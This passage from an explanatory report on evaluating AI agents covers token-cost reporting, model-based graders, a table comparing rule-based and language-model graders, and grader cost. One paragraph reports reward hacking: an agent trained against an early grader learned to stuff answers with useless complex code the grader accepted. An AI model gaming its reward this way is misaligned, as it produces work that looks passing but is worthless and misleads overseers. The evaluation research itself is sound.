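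Extra token use is easier to report than to turn into a pass or a fail. Besides the score, Kovalenko and Redchych report the share of tokens that a model uses on steps beyond the reference. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, these steps took 15.7% of the tokens it read. A developer can then decide whether the added care is worth those tokens. If a single score is necessary, a lower alignment cost for added reads or a slack like the one in IBM's PROVE keeps the penalty small.

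### Model-based graders

A language model can grade a run without a complete list of rules. It can detect that an unlisted call was a sensible precaution, or that an identity check was done on the wrong person. The developer can also instruct it to allow extra checks. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, includes a grading prompt for BFCL that describes extra calls to list a folder, change folder or read a file as acceptable.

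Froger and colleagues compared Gaia2's grader with a language model that judged each run on its own, given the agent's actions and the same criteria. Both graders used Llama 3.3 70B. Sensitivity is again calculated from the published figures.

| Grader | Tolerance | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, with a model for free text | 95% | Over 99% |
| Language model alone | 83% | About 67% |

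The model alone was worse at accepting correct runs and at catching faulty ones, of which it missed about a third. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, so a current model would probably do better.

Even the combined grader's verdicts depend on which model it uses. With Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 in place of Llama, tolerance fell from 95% to 89%, probably because Froger and colleagues had written the prompts with Llama. A team that changed its grading model between tests of two versions of an agent could mistake that drop for a regression in the agent.

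Agents can also learn to exploit a grading model. When Froger and colleagues used an early version of their grader as a training reward, the agent began to fill its answers with increasingly complex code. The answers contained no useful information, but the grader accepted them. Froger and colleagues stopped this by adding a check on the style of the answers.

Cost is becoming less of an obstacle. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shortens each trace and sends it to a model once. With GPT-5-mini, the system found a problem in 69 of 73 failed runs for about 42 cents in total. But the test included no valid runs, so it does not show how many runs like run A the system would accept.
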